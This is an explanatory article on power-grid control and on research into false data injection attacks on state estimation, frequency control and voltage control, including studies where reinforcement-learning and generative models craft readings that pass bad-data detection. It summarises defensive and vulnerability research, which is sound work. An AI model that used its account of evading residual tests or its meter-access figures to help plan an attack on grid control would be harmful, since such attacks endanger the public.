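# Learning agents and attacks on power-grid control: which attacks get easier and which protections hold

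## How does a power grid stay in balance and check its own measurements?

An electric power grid is the network of power plants, high-voltage transmission lines, substations and local distribution lines that carries electricity to its users. Grid control is the continuous work of keeping frequency, voltages and line loadings within safe limits while demand shifts and equipment fails. Operators do some of this work from a control centre, where they monitor the grid and send commands to it. Automatic devices in substations and power plants do the fastest part. All of this work depends on measurements, so engineers have closely studied attacks that falsify them, as well as attacks that send false commands or manipulate demand. Most of this research uses simulations, and in recent studies the attacker is often software that learns. Understanding these studies requires some knowledge of how a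 grid behaves when it is not under attack.

### Supply, demand and frequency

Generators have to produce electricity at the moment customers use it. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which the two governments set up after the August 2003 blackout, gave two reasons why a grid is hard to run. Electricity travels at close to the speed of light, and at the time nobody could store large quantities of it economically. It also spreads over every available path between generator and customer, with more of it taking the paths of lower resistance, and operators have no valves to direct it. To relieve an overloaded line, they mostly change how much each generator produces. Batteries have since eased the storage problem a little. FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), a staff text from the US federal energy regulator, lists fast frequency support and voltage control among the services batteries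 provide.

Frequency shows whether supply matches demand. The large generators on an alternating-current grid turn in step, and their shared speed sets the frequency, normally 60 cycles per second (hertz, or Hz) in North America and 50 in Europe. When generation falls short of demand, the rotating machines give up some of their energy of motion and slow down, so frequency drops. When generation exceeds demand, frequency rises. The *Balancing and Frequency Control Reference Document* (2021) from NERC, which writes North America's reliability standards, compares the grid to a water utility in which pumps fill a tank, customers drain it, and the water level represents frequency.

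Small frequency deviations occur all day and do no harm. Large ones make turbines vibrate and can damage their blades, and a very low frequency triggers load shedding, the automatic disconnection of some customers to save the rest of the grid. Because frequency settles at the same value across the interconnected system, a device in any substation can gauge the balance of the entire grid from its own measurements alone.

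### Voltage

Voltage, the electrical pressure that drives current through a line, differs from place to place. Operators hold it near a set value at each point mainly by adjusting reactive power, the part of alternating-current power that builds up electric and magnetic fields in equipment but cannot run a motor or lamp by itself. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Transmission lines supply it when lightly loaded and absorb it when heavily loaded. Reactive power cannot travel far under heavy load, so it must come from nearby. Too little can cause voltage to collapse uncontrollably, and too much can raise voltage beyond what the insulation can withstand, which causes electric arcs.

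The blackout of 28 April 2025 in continental Spain and Portugal was the first in Europe to begin with voltage that was too high. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, attributes it to many interacting factors, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control (*Expert Panel Final Report*, 2026). According to the report, some 355 megawatts (MW) of generation disconnected in the Granada area at 12:32:57. Another 727 MW disconnected in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and 928 MW across several provinces a second later. These losses also removed equipment that had been absorbing reactive power, so voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. By 12:33:21 Spain had lost all its alternating-current lines to France and Morocco.

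Load shedding, which cuts off customers to correct a shortage of generation, started in both countries but could not stop the collapse, because this blackout had begun with excess voltage. Spain had shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but staff switched them by hand, and about 42 percent of that capacity was unconnected at 12:32. The separation from France came 24 seconds after the first large disconnection, which was too little time for anyone to go through a switching procedure.

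### The layers of control

Several kinds of control act on a grid at once, each at its own speed.

Protective relays act fastest. They are local devices that disconnect equipment when current, voltage or frequency leaves safe limits. Relays also shed load, cutting off preselected blocks of customers within seconds or fractions of a second when frequency falls to a preset value. When a relay disconnects a power line to protect it from damage, the power it was carrying moves to other lines, and if those overload, their relays disconnect them too. In 2003 the loss of one heavily loaded line in Ohio started a cascade of this kind.

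Inertia is more a physical property of the grid than a control. Heavy turbines and generators store a great deal of energy as they spin. When a large power plant fails, they release some of it, which slows the fall in frequency and gives the other layers several seconds to respond. Solar panels, batteries and many wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic converters that have no inertia of their own. Inverter controls can imitate inertia, with varying success.

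Governors are the speed controls on individual generators and work much like cruise control in a car. Each one senses frequency at its own machine and raises output when frequency drops. On a typical setting, a 3 Hz drop would call for an increase equal to the generator's full capacity, so a 0.3 Hz drop calls for about a tenth of that. Governors stop the fall but leave frequency somewhat below normal.

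Automatic generation control brings it back. This is the central control loop that adjusts power plants to keep frequency and cross-border flows on target, and it works from one number, the area control error (ACE). Leaving aside small corrections for faulty meters, NERC defines it as

ACE = (actual net outflow − scheduled net outflow) − 10B × (actual frequency − scheduled frequency)

where B, a negative number, is the area's agreed share in supporting frequency, in megawatts per 0.1 Hz. Take an area with B = −50 that has arranged to import 300 MW and is in fact importing 310, while frequency stands at 60.01 Hz. The first bracket gives −310 + 300 = −10 MW. The second part gives −10 × (−50) × 0.01 = +5 MW. The error is −5 MW, so the area should generate 5 MW more. Only two live quantities enter the sum, the flows on the lines to neighbouring areas and the frequency, and a fresh result follows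 at least every six seconds.

The grid can manage for a while without this loop. During the 2003 blackout, the Ohio utility FirstEnergy lost it twice, for 14 minutes and then for 13, and the Task Force found no sign that these losses contributed to the blackout. Two short gaps at one utility are weak evidence about what would happen if the loop were lost for longer or kept running on wrong numbers.

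Operators act last, bringing reserve plants into service and redirecting flows by changing generators' output. They also prepare for the next failure under the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any single major component. After a component fails, operators work out which loss would now be the worst and adjust the system until it could withstand that loss too. Under the rules in force in 2003, they had at most 30 minutes to do this. In a few areas, such as some densely populated cities, operators prepare for two simultaneous losses.

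| Layer | When it acts | What it works from |
|---|---|---|
| Protective relays, including load shedding | Fractions of a second to seconds | Readings at the equipment |
| Inertia | 0–12 seconds | Physics of rotating machines |
| Governors | First seconds to about a minute | Frequency at the generator |
| Automatic generation control | 1–10 minutes | Measurements sent to the control centre |
| Operators and reserves | 10 minutes to hours | Measurements, alarms and calculations at the control centre |

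### From the substation to the control centre

Instrument transformers scale down the current and voltage of a line leaving a substation to levels that a meter can handle, and the meter converts the result into a power reading. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, collects this reading and others, such as whether each circuit breaker is open or closed. It sends them by telephone line, fibre, radio or satellite to a server at the control centre, which typically polls its substations every two to six seconds. Software there shows operators the readings and sounds an alarm if one is out of range. Commands travel the same route in reverse, so an operator can open a breaker many miles away.

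Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) is the system that carries measurements to the control centre and commands back to the equipment. It is part of operational technology, the computers and networks that run physical equipment. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, notes that devices such as protective relays may report directly to the central server, and that in most cases they can also act without instructions from it.

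Every step adds some error. The transformers are slightly inaccurate, conversion and storage round the numbers off, and links drop messages. Readings can also be taken a few seconds apart, so they don't all show the grid at the same moment. A phasor measurement unit, a sensor that reports time-stamped voltage and current many times a second, avoids most of this timing problem.

NIST describes a hypothetical case in which a control centre loses its view of the grid because a microwave link fails, which leads to the shutdown of a large generator and then to a cascade. Actual failures have been milder. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) covers 220 reported failures of energy management systems, the computers with which control centres monitor and steer the grid. The typical outage lasted about an hour, and none caused a loss of generation, transmission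 lines or customer supply. This suggests that the grid tolerates ordinary computer trouble well, but it is weaker evidence about computer trouble that coincides with other failures, as happened in Ohio in 2003.

### State estimation

A control centre has thousands of readings, all a little wrong, and no direct measurement of some of the quantities its operators need. State estimation is the calculation that combines these readings into one consistent picture of the grid. The American engineer Fred Schweppe introduced it to power systems in 1968. It is now an essential part of almost every energy management system, according to the university lecture *Power system state estimation* (Zhu, 2013).

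The calculation starts from the grid's state, written x: the voltage at every node of the network, together with its phase angle, which is the timing of its wave relative to the others. Given those and the layout of the network, the laws of physics fix every flow on every line. Write z for the list of actual meter readings and h(x) for the readings that perfect meters would give if the state were x. Then

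z = h(x) + e

where e stands for the meters' errors. There have to be more readings than unknowns, since the surplus is what makes checking possible. The software then looks for the state x̂ that fits the readings best, which means the one that makes this sum as small as possible:

J(x) = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ(x)) / σᵢ]²

Here σᵢ is the typical size of meter i's error, so more accurate meters get more weight. Because the equations are nonlinear, the software starts from a guess and improves it step by step. This takes one to two seconds for a network of 3,000 nodes, according to Zhu.

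What remains is the residual, the gap between what a meter reports and what the estimated picture says it should report:

r = z − h(x̂)

Healthy meters leave small residuals, so the standard test, called bad data detection, raises an alarm when residuals are too large. In its usual form, described in *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (Liu, Wu and Liu, 2026), the software calculates J at the best estimate x̂ and raises an alarm if J(x̂) exceeds a threshold τ. The threshold comes from the chi-square distribution and depends on the number of surplus readings and the false-alarm rate the operator will accept. At a rate of 1 percent, about one clean set of readings in a hundred sets off the alarm. A lower threshold catches smaller errors but causes more false alarms. A second test divides each residual by its expected spread, and the reading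 with the largest result is the most likely to be faulty.

### A worked example

Suppose 100 MW enters a substation and leaves on two lines, 60 MW on line A and 40 MW on line B, with no losses. The meter on line A is faulty and reads 70 MW. The simplest check compares the power entering with the power leaving and needs no statistics. The outgoing readings add up to 110 MW, 10 MW more than the power entering. Control centres can run checks like this before state estimation begins.

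The estimate assumes that each meter is normally accurate to about 1 MW. With three readings and two unknown flows, there is one surplus reading. The best fit spreads the 10 MW mismatch evenly, giving 103.3 MW in and 66.7 and 36.7 MW out. Each residual is 3.3 MW in size and J is about 33, which is above the threshold of 6.6 for a 1 percent false-alarm rate, so the alarm goes off. But because the three residuals are equally large, the operator can't tell from them which meter is at fault.

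A fourth meter settles it. Put one at the far end of line A, where it correctly reads 60:

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) | Residual ÷ expected spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 | 102 | −2 | 3.2 |
| Line A, near end | 70 | 64 | +6 | 7.7 |
| Line B | 40 | 38 | +2 | 3.2 |
| Line A, far end | 60 | 64 | −4 | 5.2 |

J is now 60, above the threshold of 9.2, and the faulty meter stands out in the last column. Without its reading, the other three agree exactly, at 100, 60 and 40.

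The check depends on redundant meters. With only the incoming meter and the faulty one, the software would calculate 30 MW on line B and find nothing wrong, because there would be no third reading to contradict it. Zhu calls a meter in this position a critical measurement, one whose residual is always zero however wrong the reading is. More generally, because the test detects disagreement between readings, it is better at catching a broken meter, whose error is unrelated to its neighbours' readings, than false data injection, in which an attacker replaces true measurements with false ones to mislead operators or automatic control.

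### When the picture fails

State estimation also assumes that the software has the right map of the network, with every line correctly marked as in or out of service. On 14 August 2003 the map was wrong, and the Task Force traced what followed at MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability for a large part of the Midwest, including FirstEnergy's grid in northern Ohio.

At about 12:15, MISO's state estimator produced a result with an unacceptably large mismatch because the software listed an out-of-service line as in service. The estimator normally ran automatically every five minutes. An analyst turned this off to look for the error, corrected the error, and went to lunch without turning the automatic runs back on. Colleagues noticed at about 14:40. By then a tree had put a second line out of service, the software had the wrong status for that line too, and the estimator failed again.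 It returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

Contingency analysis uses the estimated state to work out what would overload if a given line or generator failed, which is how a control centre checks the N-1 rule. Without an estimate, MISO could not run this analysis, so it could not see that losing one more line in Ohio would overload others, and it issued no warning. FirstEnergy's alarm software had stopped shortly after 14:14, and its operators did not know. No attacker was involved. The mismatch at 12:15 did show that the map was wrong, as it should have, but the trouble came from what people did in the next four hours.

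### Two kinds of learning agent

In computing, an agent is a program that repeatedly observes something, chooses an action and observes the result. There are two kinds in research on grid attacks, and they acquire their abilities in very different ways.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a number its designers attach to good results. Engineers also train such agents for ordinary grid work. For example, an agent that manages voltage might read the voltages in a simulated network, switch a reactor on or off, and earn a high reward whenever all the voltages stay within limits. Over many thousands of attempts, it learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what it observes.

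A learning agent needs something to observe, a set of actions to choose from, a score, and a great deal of practice. No operator would let it practise on a live grid, so it trains in a simulator, and how well its policy works afterwards depends on how closely the simulator resembles the real network. Once trained, the agent needs live readings of the kind it practised on and a way to carry out its choices. It can then respond quickly, often in thousandths of a second.

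A language-model agent is a large language model that plans and acts through software tools. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text. The agent then receives a goal in ordinary words and writes a next step, such as reading a file or running a program. The surrounding software carries out the step and returns the output as text, which the model uses to choose what to do next. Developers also train many language models with reinforcement learning, but the resulting agent can do many kinds of tasks, whereas an agent trained in a grid simulator can do only one task on one model of a grid.

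A language-model agent can therefore work on a system without practicing on it first, but it needs tools, access to the computers those tools work on, and results in a form it can read. If no tool reports the voltage at a substation, the agent cannot tell what its last action did there. Each step usually takes seconds or longer, so the agent works at about the pace of automatic generation control or a human operator, far too slowly to act before a relay does.

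## What can false measurements do to a control centre?

Bad data detection looks for readings that contradict each other. In *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) found that the standard test raises no alarm if false readings agree with one another and with the physics of the grid. They first presented this result at a computer security conference in 2009, and much of the later research on false data injection builds on it.

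Power engineers had worked on bad readings for decades by then, and some of their methods could handle several faulty meters with related errors. But all of the methods assumed that wrong readings produce large residuals, so they protected less against deliberate falsification than they first seemed to.

### Why the residual does not change

A broken meter stands out because its neighbours still report the real flows. But if an attacker alters a group of readings so that together they describe a possible but false state of the grid, the software will find a state that fits them as well as the true state fitted the true readings. The only residuals left are ordinary meter errors, so the total J stays in its normal range. Lowering the alarm threshold would mostly produce more false alarms.

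Liu, Ning and Reiter simulated false-measurement attacks on five standard networks with 9 to 300 nodes. In the largest, which has 1,122 meters, an attacker who wanted to put a particular error into one estimated quantity needed to control only ten meters in most cases. This shows a weakness in the calculation, but the simulations did not cover how hard it would be to reach ten meters in guarded substations or what a control centre would do with the wrong estimate.

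### What the attacker needs

The attacker has to know the grid, including which lines and equipment are in service at that moment. Liu, Ning and Reiter note that this configuration changes often because of daily maintenance and unexpected outages, and that normally only the control centres have current information about it. Even insiders can get it wrong, as MISO did twice on the day of the 2003 blackout.

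The attacker must also be able to change several measurements at once, either at the meters or on the way to the estimator. A change to a single reading that can be checked against other meters looks like a meter fault.

The false readings also have to be plausible, because operators know roughly how much electricity a city uses on a weekday afternoon, whatever the residuals are. Researchers usually represent this by limiting how far the false readings may move apparent demand. *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mostly allows shifts of 10 or 20 percent at any one place, because larger ones are easy to notice. The attacker also has to keep the false readings consistent with the real grid, which changes as power plants respond.

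Finally, a wrong estimate affects the flow of power only if a person or an automated system acts on it. In a typical control centre, people take part in these decisions, and Liu, Ning and Reiter thought that experienced operators might notice that something was wrong.

### Partial knowledge and the full grid model

Researchers have weakened the first of these requirements. *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2021) lists several studies of attackers with incomplete information about the network. In their 2026 work on detecting such attacks, Liu, Wu and Liu call the need for system information one of the main practical limits of the original method. They note that later variants need less information or access to fewer meters. Other researchers train neural networks on recorded measurements, an approach the next section covers.

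The 2009 result used a linear grid model, which leaves out reactive power and treats voltages as the same everywhere. Engineers often use this model because the full nonlinear calculation takes longer and sometimes fails to reach an answer. But the linear model becomes inaccurate on large networks, and the authors warned that attacks based on it might have limited effect there. Readings that fit the linear model perfectly do not quite fit the real grid, and a nonlinear estimator can detect the difference.

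The review *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026) treats nonlinearity as an advantage for the operator. To get past a nonlinear estimator, an attacker would need to know the operator's current estimate, which is hard to obtain in practice. However, in *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) simulated false data that passed a nonlinear estimator and led to overloaded lines.

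*Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) considers all the combinations of readings that the laws of power flow allow, given where the meters are. Any false readings in this set may be indistinguishable from real ones by their residuals, whether or not the attacker has a detailed model of the grid. Xiao and Weng demonstrate this with false data produced without such a model.

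These findings can be reconciled because the review covers how hard it is for an attacker to prepare false readings that fit, while Xiao and Weng examine what the test can detect once the readings do fit. A nonlinear estimator probably makes such readings harder to prepare, but the test still cannot detect false readings that are consistent with each other. The need for write access has changed less, since under either model the attacker still has to alter enough readings for them to agree.

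### Wrong dispatch

If the control centre accepts false measurements as real, their effect depends on which part of the centre uses them and whether a person decides whether to operate the equipment.

| What goes wrong | What it works from | Does a person have to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch of power plants | Estimated demand and line flows | Not necessarily; software calculates the outputs, though operators can step in |
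| Warnings about the next failure | The state estimate | Yes; the harm comes from what operators do, or fail to do |
| Automatic generation control | Cross-border flows and frequency | No |
| Voltage control from the control centre | Voltage readings | Yes, where staff switch equipment or call power plants |
| Market prices | Estimated flows and which lines are full | No |

Researchers have studied how false readings affect dispatch in particular detail. Every 5 to 15 minutes, dispatch software works out the cheapest set of power plant outputs that meets demand without overloading any line. If false readings make demand appear to move from one area to another, a heavily used line can appear to have spare capacity. The software then schedules more power over it, and because real demand hasn't moved, the line carries more than it should. Liang and colleagues found in simulation that moderate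 shifts in apparent demand were enough to overload lines this way.

Chu and colleagues, including two of the same three researchers, repeated the exercise with a more realistic control centre and got a very different result. They used an artificial model of the Texas grid with 2,000 nodes, 3,210 lines and transformers, and 432 generators. The dispatch software in the earlier studies only kept present flows within limits. A modern control centre also runs contingency analysis and dispatches plants so that the grid would survive the next failure.

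In one test at the hour of highest demand, an attack designed around the simpler kind of dispatch should have overloaded a transformer that was 77 percent loaded. In the simulated control centre, the flow through the transformer did not change. The N-1 rule had already kept the equipment well below its limits, so the software did not need to change the dispatch in response to the false shift in demand.

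The researchers then tested a far stronger attacker with complete knowledge of the control centre's software, equipment ratings, costs and reserve rules, though they admit that such an attacker is extremely unlikely. Even this attacker overloaded no line while all equipment was in service. They tried attacks on the five most heavily loaded lines and transformers, with apparent demand shifts of up to 90 percent, and still found no overloads.

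False data could still leave the grid exposed to a later failure. Before the attack, there were 25 lines and transformers that the loss of some other component would load above 90 percent of their limits. For eight of these, the strong attacker could cause a dispatch under which that loss would lead to an overload. Most of the overloads were below 10 percent, and a line takes time to heat up, which gives operators a chance to respond. In one case, the real flow after the failure would have been 112 percent of the limit, so the grid no longer met the N-1 rule, but the operator's own analysis showed no problem.

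The attack also involved many more measurements. In one example, the attacker had to falsify the estimated state at 250 nodes where customers draw power, which meant controlling measurements across an area of more than 800 nodes. Chu and colleagues call this almost half the system. In the original result, ten meters were enough to make one estimated number wrong, but here the attacker was trying to change how the grid operated. The researchers add that somebody who could knock out transmission lines at will could shut down the system without false data.

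This is the best evidence in this group of studies that ordinary operating practice limits the damage. But the result comes from one artificial grid and covers overloaded lines, so it provides little evidence about frequency or voltage. The method for finding the worst attack also did not always find it. And the protection depends on the control centre following the N-1 rule, which a control centre in Ohio did not do in 2003.

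### Frequency, voltage and prices

Automatic generation control is more exposed than dispatch in one respect. It works directly from meter readings, so the residual test usually doesn't protect it, and it acts without waiting for an operator. Liu, Wu and Liu list it among the targets that researchers have studied in simulation, and there is also a real case, though it was accidental.

At 13:25 on 9 January 2019, a telecommunications line between an Austrian and a German substation failed, and the readings for four cross-border lines froze at the German operator TenneT. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Significant Frequency Deviations* (2019) describes what followed. The equipment sent a new value only when a reading changed, so a failed link looked the same as a steady flow. TenneT's system then copied each frozen value and passed the two copies to the controller as a main and a backup reading,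 so the two always agreed. The controller's figure for the area control error was wrong by up to 1,000 MW, and the frequency across continental Europe ran an average of 0.03 Hz low for about 44 hours.

On the evening of 10 January this coincided with one of the regular frequency dips that occur when market schedules change on the hour. The frequency dropped to 49.808 Hz, the largest deviation since 2006. About 1,700 MW of industrial demand in France disconnected automatically under contracts that provide for this. For a moment nearly all of the fastest reserves were in use, and another large disturbance could have cut off other customers.

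The coordinating operators noticed the low frequency after about 20 hours. They saw that the area control errors added up to a surplus of power, which contradicted the low frequency, so somebody's input had to be wrong. TenneT's figures looked normal, and a phone check with its neighbours seemed to confirm them. The next morning, staff compared the controller's inputs with readings from different measuring points and found that they didn't match.

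The frozen reading lasted almost two days, even though it was a much cruder error than a carefully chosen false reading would be. But every operator in Europe could measure the frequency, which showed that something was wrong well before anyone knew what. ENTSO-E has since reported that the operators introduced better ways to detect frozen measurements, along with tests of data quality and comparisons between data sources.

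The evidence on voltage is thinner. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* lists voltage collapse among the possible results of a wrong estimate. The risk depends on how much of the voltage control goes through the control centre. On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, generators in Ohio were adjusting their reactive power automatically as grid conditions changed. FirstEnergy's operator, who saw voltages sagging, also phoned one plant after another to ask for more reactive power, and several replied that they were already near their limit. False voltage readings at the control centre could have misled the operator, but they would not have changed the generators' own measurements.

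False measurements can distort electricity prices and cause financial damage even while all the equipment works normally. In many electricity markets, each place on the grid has its own price, which rises where full lines keep cheaper power out. A false estimate can make a line look full when it isn't, or the reverse, and shift money between buyers and sellers. The review also describes attacks that repeatedly send out false price information. In these studies, power plants produce too much, which causes economic losses and poorer power quality.

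### What lost estimates and alarms did in 2003

Unlike simulated control centres, real operators may not follow their procedures when they have a wrong picture of the grid. The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and some places had no power for four days. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes in detail what people could and couldn't see beforehand.

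Neither MISO's state estimator nor FirstEnergy's alarms were working at 14:32, when a neighbouring utility, AEP, called FirstEnergy to say that a shared 345-kilovolt line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's operator had no alarm for it and dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant. The company's computer staff knew that servers had failed but did not tell the operators, and nobody told the computer staff about the alarms until 15:42.

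Meanwhile FirstEnergy was losing its main lines to overgrown trees. One went out at 15:05 while carrying only 44 percent of its rated load. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines, and two more went out at 15:32 and 15:41, at 88 and 93 percent. According to the Task Force's simulations, the grid stopped meeting the N-1 rule when the first line went out. FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis, and its operators did not know that this line was out.

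By about 15:46 they had begun to understand. Only disconnecting customers using at least 1,500 MW around Cleveland and Akron might still have prevented the blackout, and it may already have been too late. Nobody disconnected them, and the cascade began at 16:06.

The missing estimate and alarms were only part of the cause. The Task Force also blamed FirstEnergy's poor understanding of its own voltage problems, its failure to trim trees, and weak support from the organisations that oversaw the region. Without the estimate and alarms, the operators lost the time they had to respond, roughly 40 minutes between the first of the three line failures and the point when it was probably too late.

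FirstEnergy's operators were better off in one way than victims of false data injection would be, because their measurements stayed correct. FirstEnergy's system kept collecting the measurements and sending them to other companies, and an operator who knew that the alarms had failed could have checked the screens by hand. With false data, the screens themselves would be wrong. But AEP noticed the 14:27 disconnection from its own end of the line, and it would still have noticed if an attacker had corrupted only FirstEnergy's readings.

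Investigators looked for sabotage and found no evidence that malicious actors, worms or viruses had caused or contributed to the blackout. They concluded that al-Qaeda's claims of responsibility did not fit the facts.

### Has anyone done this to a real grid?

A search of the web and research preprints on 6 December 2026, which did not include news archives, found no public report of false data injection against a real grid's state estimator. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because the search was limited, such an attack is designed to set off no alarm, and a utility that discovered one might not publish it. The figures for meters, demand shifts and overloads therefore all come from simulations. The attackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 opened circuit breakers remotely and did not need to fool an estimator.

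## Which attacks become easier when the attacker can learn?

Chu and colleagues gave their strongest simulated attacker complete knowledge of the control centre. Real attackers know much less, and for about a decade researchers have been testing whether software that learns can make up for the missing knowledge. Learning helps with some parts of an attack and does nothing for others, so this section covers each of the four things an attack on grid control needs separately.

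### Access, knowledge, planning and feedback

Access is the ability to read or change something in the real system, such as the measurements from a substation or the commands sent to it. Reading and changing are separate abilities, so someone who has copied a substation's readings for a year may still be unable to change them.

Knowledge of the grid covers the layout of its lines, the ratings of its equipment, what is in service today, and how the control centre's software turns readings into decisions.

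Planning an attack means deciding what to do, and then what to do next once the grid and its automatic controls have responded.

Feedback is any way for the attacker to observe what its last action did. Frequency is the easiest signal to observe because it settles at the same value across the grid. The control centre's view of the grid's state is much harder to observe from outside.

It is plausible that learning can replace some of the knowledge and much of the planning an attack requires, but that it cannot supply access and needs feedback to work at all. Published studies support the claim about knowledge and planning. They provide little evidence about access, because nearly all of them assume the attacker already has it. The argument that learning cannot supply access is that an agent trained in a grid simulator only chooses which numbers to inject or which devices to switch, and has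 no means of getting into the computers that would carry out its choices. Language-model agents can operate computers, so they need to be considered separately.

Access also gets harder as the intended damage grows. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that an attack causing $100 billion in damage would have to cut power to some 100 million people for about a week. That is about ten thousand times as much disruption as any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The report found no single technical bottleneck. The attacker seemed to be limited by the capacity to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, and better false readings would help little with that. Attacks causing $10 billion in damage looked qualitatively easier, so the limit is weaker at smaller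 scales.

### False data against state estimation

An attacker traditionally needed an accurate, up-to-date model of the grid to get false readings past bad data detection. Most of the 101 publications covered by *Comprehensive Survey and Taxonomies of False Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system, while about a fifth use methods that work from recorded data instead. *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* (Pan, Teixeira and colleagues, 2017) calculates how likely an operator is to detect an attacker with limited knowledge or resources, and shows that the attacker depends heavily on knowledge.

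Luo and Xiao (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Vulnerability Analysis of Data Injection Attack for Smart Grids*, used a reinforcement-learning agent to attack a simulated 14-node network without one piece of that knowledge, a map of the network's layout. The agent succeeded more often than the benchmark method and needed to alter fewer meters. But it still needed a good deal of read access, because it watched the meter readings and the condition of the grid as it worked. The network was also very small compared with the artificial Texas grid that Chu and colleagues used, which has 2,000 nodes.

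*GenAI-FDIA* (2026) compares 20 generative models, programs that learn from examples to produce similar data. It aims to supply training data for detectors, since real grid measurements are scarce and commercially sensitive. On a 14-node network, every model got at least 86.6 percent of its false data past the standard test. On a 30-node network, the figure was about 55 percent. An extra step meant to make the data obey the physics of the grid distorted the data and lowered the figure to below 2 percent. A corrected version of that step raised it to 100 percent.

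These figures come from one small network and vary widely with one software choice, so they are a poor guide to machine-generated data in general. A steadier result from the comparison is that when the programs had less information about the grid's layout, their false data became measurably easier to detect.

In the newest and largest of the three studies, *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN*, Islam, Kurban and colleagues (2026) trained a generative model on past sensor readings from a simulated 300-node network. For demand they used a year of hourly figures from PJM, a US transmission organisation, and synthetic profiles for the individual nodes. They tested attackers who already controlled 10, 30, 60 or 100 percent of the sensors. On average, about 83 percent of the false data passed the standard test on J, and 86 percent passed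 the test of the largest residual relative to its expected spread. Their method's combined score for stealth and effect was more than three times that of the best of seven earlier methods.

About one attempt in six therefore set off the standard alarm. An attacker with a perfect model would set it off only at its ordinary false-alarm rate, perhaps one time in a hundred. The difference matters more the longer an attack has to last. A control centre may run its estimator every five minutes, and if the attacker had an independent 83 percent chance of avoiding the alarm on each run, it would get through ten runs in a row only about one time in six. This is a rough illustration, because failures probably cluster and an operator might dismiss a single alarm.

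The 300-node result also depends on access to many meters. In the 2009 study, an attacker with full knowledge of a network that size could usually falsify one estimated quantity by controlling ten of its 1,122 meters. A tenth of those meters would be about 112. The two studies measured different things, but the learning attacker seems to make up for missing knowledge partly with more access. Islam and colleagues also measured the effect on the estimate, finding that the apparent location of demand was off by about 22 percent on average. They did not trace the error through to dispatch, where the N-1 rule absorbed most of the harm in Chu and colleagues' simulations.

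Learning from recorded data requires someone to record it first, which can take several hours according to *Blending Data and Physics Against False Data Injection Attack* (2022), a paper about defence. The paper assumes an attacker who can read and change every sensor, but concedes that the knowledge this attacker needs may be impractical to obtain in real-time operation. That assumption is sensible for testing a defence, but it makes the paper a poor source on how likely such attacks are. Liu, Wu and Liu found that machine-generated readings can also carry a detectable signature.

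### False data against frequency control

An attacker who wanted to disturb a grid's frequency used to need to know how that grid responds to changes, including how its generators swing against one another. In *On the Use of Reinforcement Learning for Attacking and Defending Load Frequency Control*, Mohamed and Kundur (2023) tested agents that had no prior knowledge of the system. In simulation, the agents attacked load frequency control, the part of automatic generation control that holds frequency on target, by falsifying data or switching load. They could observe the frequency, and the researchers gave them control of specific communication channels. The attacks caused protective relays to disconnect generators.

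Earlier work on switching attacks assumed that the attacker must first study how the grid oscillates. Mohamed and Kundur conclude that a trained agent does not necessarily need that information, which they find alarming.

The agent's attack changed frequency more slowly and took longer to trigger the relays than the best possible attack, which was calculated from full knowledge of the system. But both attacks triggered the relays, so in this test the attacker didn't need the best possible attack.

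The attacker may still need knowledge of the grid. The agent received no description of it, but practised on a simulated grid that somebody had to build, so some of the knowledge is needed during training instead of during the attack. However, Mohamed and Kundur report that a single agent succeeded against different systems, and that agents trained on simplified models destabilised more detailed ones. The practice model may therefore not have to match its target closely, at least when both are simulations.

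The detailed models were of microgrids, small local networks that can run on their own. A microgrid has few generators and little inertia, so a modest disturbance changes its frequency a lot. The January 2019 incident in continental Europe gives some idea of how much harder it is to shift the frequency of a large interconnected grid. A steady, accidental error of up to 1,000 MW left frequency only 0.03 Hz low on average. A deliberate attack that responded to the grid could do more harm.

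*Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a conference paper from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, studies attacks on primary frequency control, the fast response that governors provide on conventional generators. In this study, smart inverters provided the response, using settings received over a communication network. The agent learned which false data would manipulate those settings most effectively, with potentially catastrophic consequences. The laboratory's earlier poster (2023) reported success against a simpler controller that adjusts power in fixed proportion to the frequency error. Both studies aimed to find weaknesses before an attacker does, and both assumed that false data could already reach the controller.

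### False data against voltage control

Voltage depends on local conditions, so an attacker traditionally needed a detailed model of the targeted part of the grid. *Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning-Based False Data Injection Attack to Automatic Voltage Control*, by Chen and colleagues (2018), is the main study of attacks on voltage control that use learning. According to *Impact Analysis of False Data Injection Attacks on Automatic Voltage Regulators*, Chen and colleagues demonstrated a remote attack with limited knowledge of the grid.

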